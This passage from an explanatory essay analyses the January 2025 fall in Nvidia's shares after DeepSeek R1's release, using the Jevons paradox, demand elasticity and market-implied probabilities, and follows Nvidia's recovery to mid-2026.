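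A price cut can also raise total spending, however. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Suppose the price of using AI falls by a factor k and use rises by a factor k^ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Spending then changes by a factor

k^(ε − 1).

With k = 27, an elasticity of 0.8 would cut spending roughly in half, and an elasticity of 1.2 would nearly double it. The argument over Nvidia was largely about whether ε is above or below 1, and R1's release contained no evidence on that. Reasoning models give some grounds for expecting a high elasticity, because they get better results the longer they run, so their users always have a reason to buy more computation.

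The first evidence from buyers came that week, when Microsoft and Meta reported earnings and showed no sign of cutting their AI spending, according to Newcomer, a venture capital newsletter. On Thursday the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was raising money at almost double its previous valuation. Neither fact settles the question, because companies rarely revise their plans within a week and OpenAI's investors had been negotiating before the crash.

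Other explanations give R1 a smaller role. Nvidia's shares had just climbed on Stargate, and they were expensive enough that many holders may have been looking for a reason to sell. Sosnick, writing that Monday, described the fall as a reassessment of the assumptions behind the AI rally. Emanuel's post contained several arguments against Nvidia that had nothing to do with China. These factors help explain why the fall came that Monday and was so steep, but they explain less well why power companies fell too, since a general sell-off of expensive shares would not have been so concentrated in companies that supply data centres.

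A share price, like a contract's price, can be read as an average over scenarios. If investors believed that cheap AI would halve Nvidia's value in the pessimists' scenario, a 17% fall means that they had raised that scenario's probability by 34 percentage points. By Tuesday afternoon the shares were about 12% below Friday's level, which corresponds to 24 points. Given what people knew that week, a one-in-four chance that the whole business depended on a mistaken theory was not absurd, but it was a lot to conclude from a model that had been public for seven days.

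The pessimists' scenario did not happen. The *State of AI Report* judged in 2025 that Nvidia remained dominant and that its challengers had not taken a significant share of the market. In July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Investors who sold at the close on 27 January missed a gain of more than a third in less than six months. In June 2026 Polymarket traders gave Nvidia a 91% to 95% chance of being the world's largest company at the end of the month. Trading on that contract exceeded $3 million, about as much as on all thirteen contracts on DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals combined.
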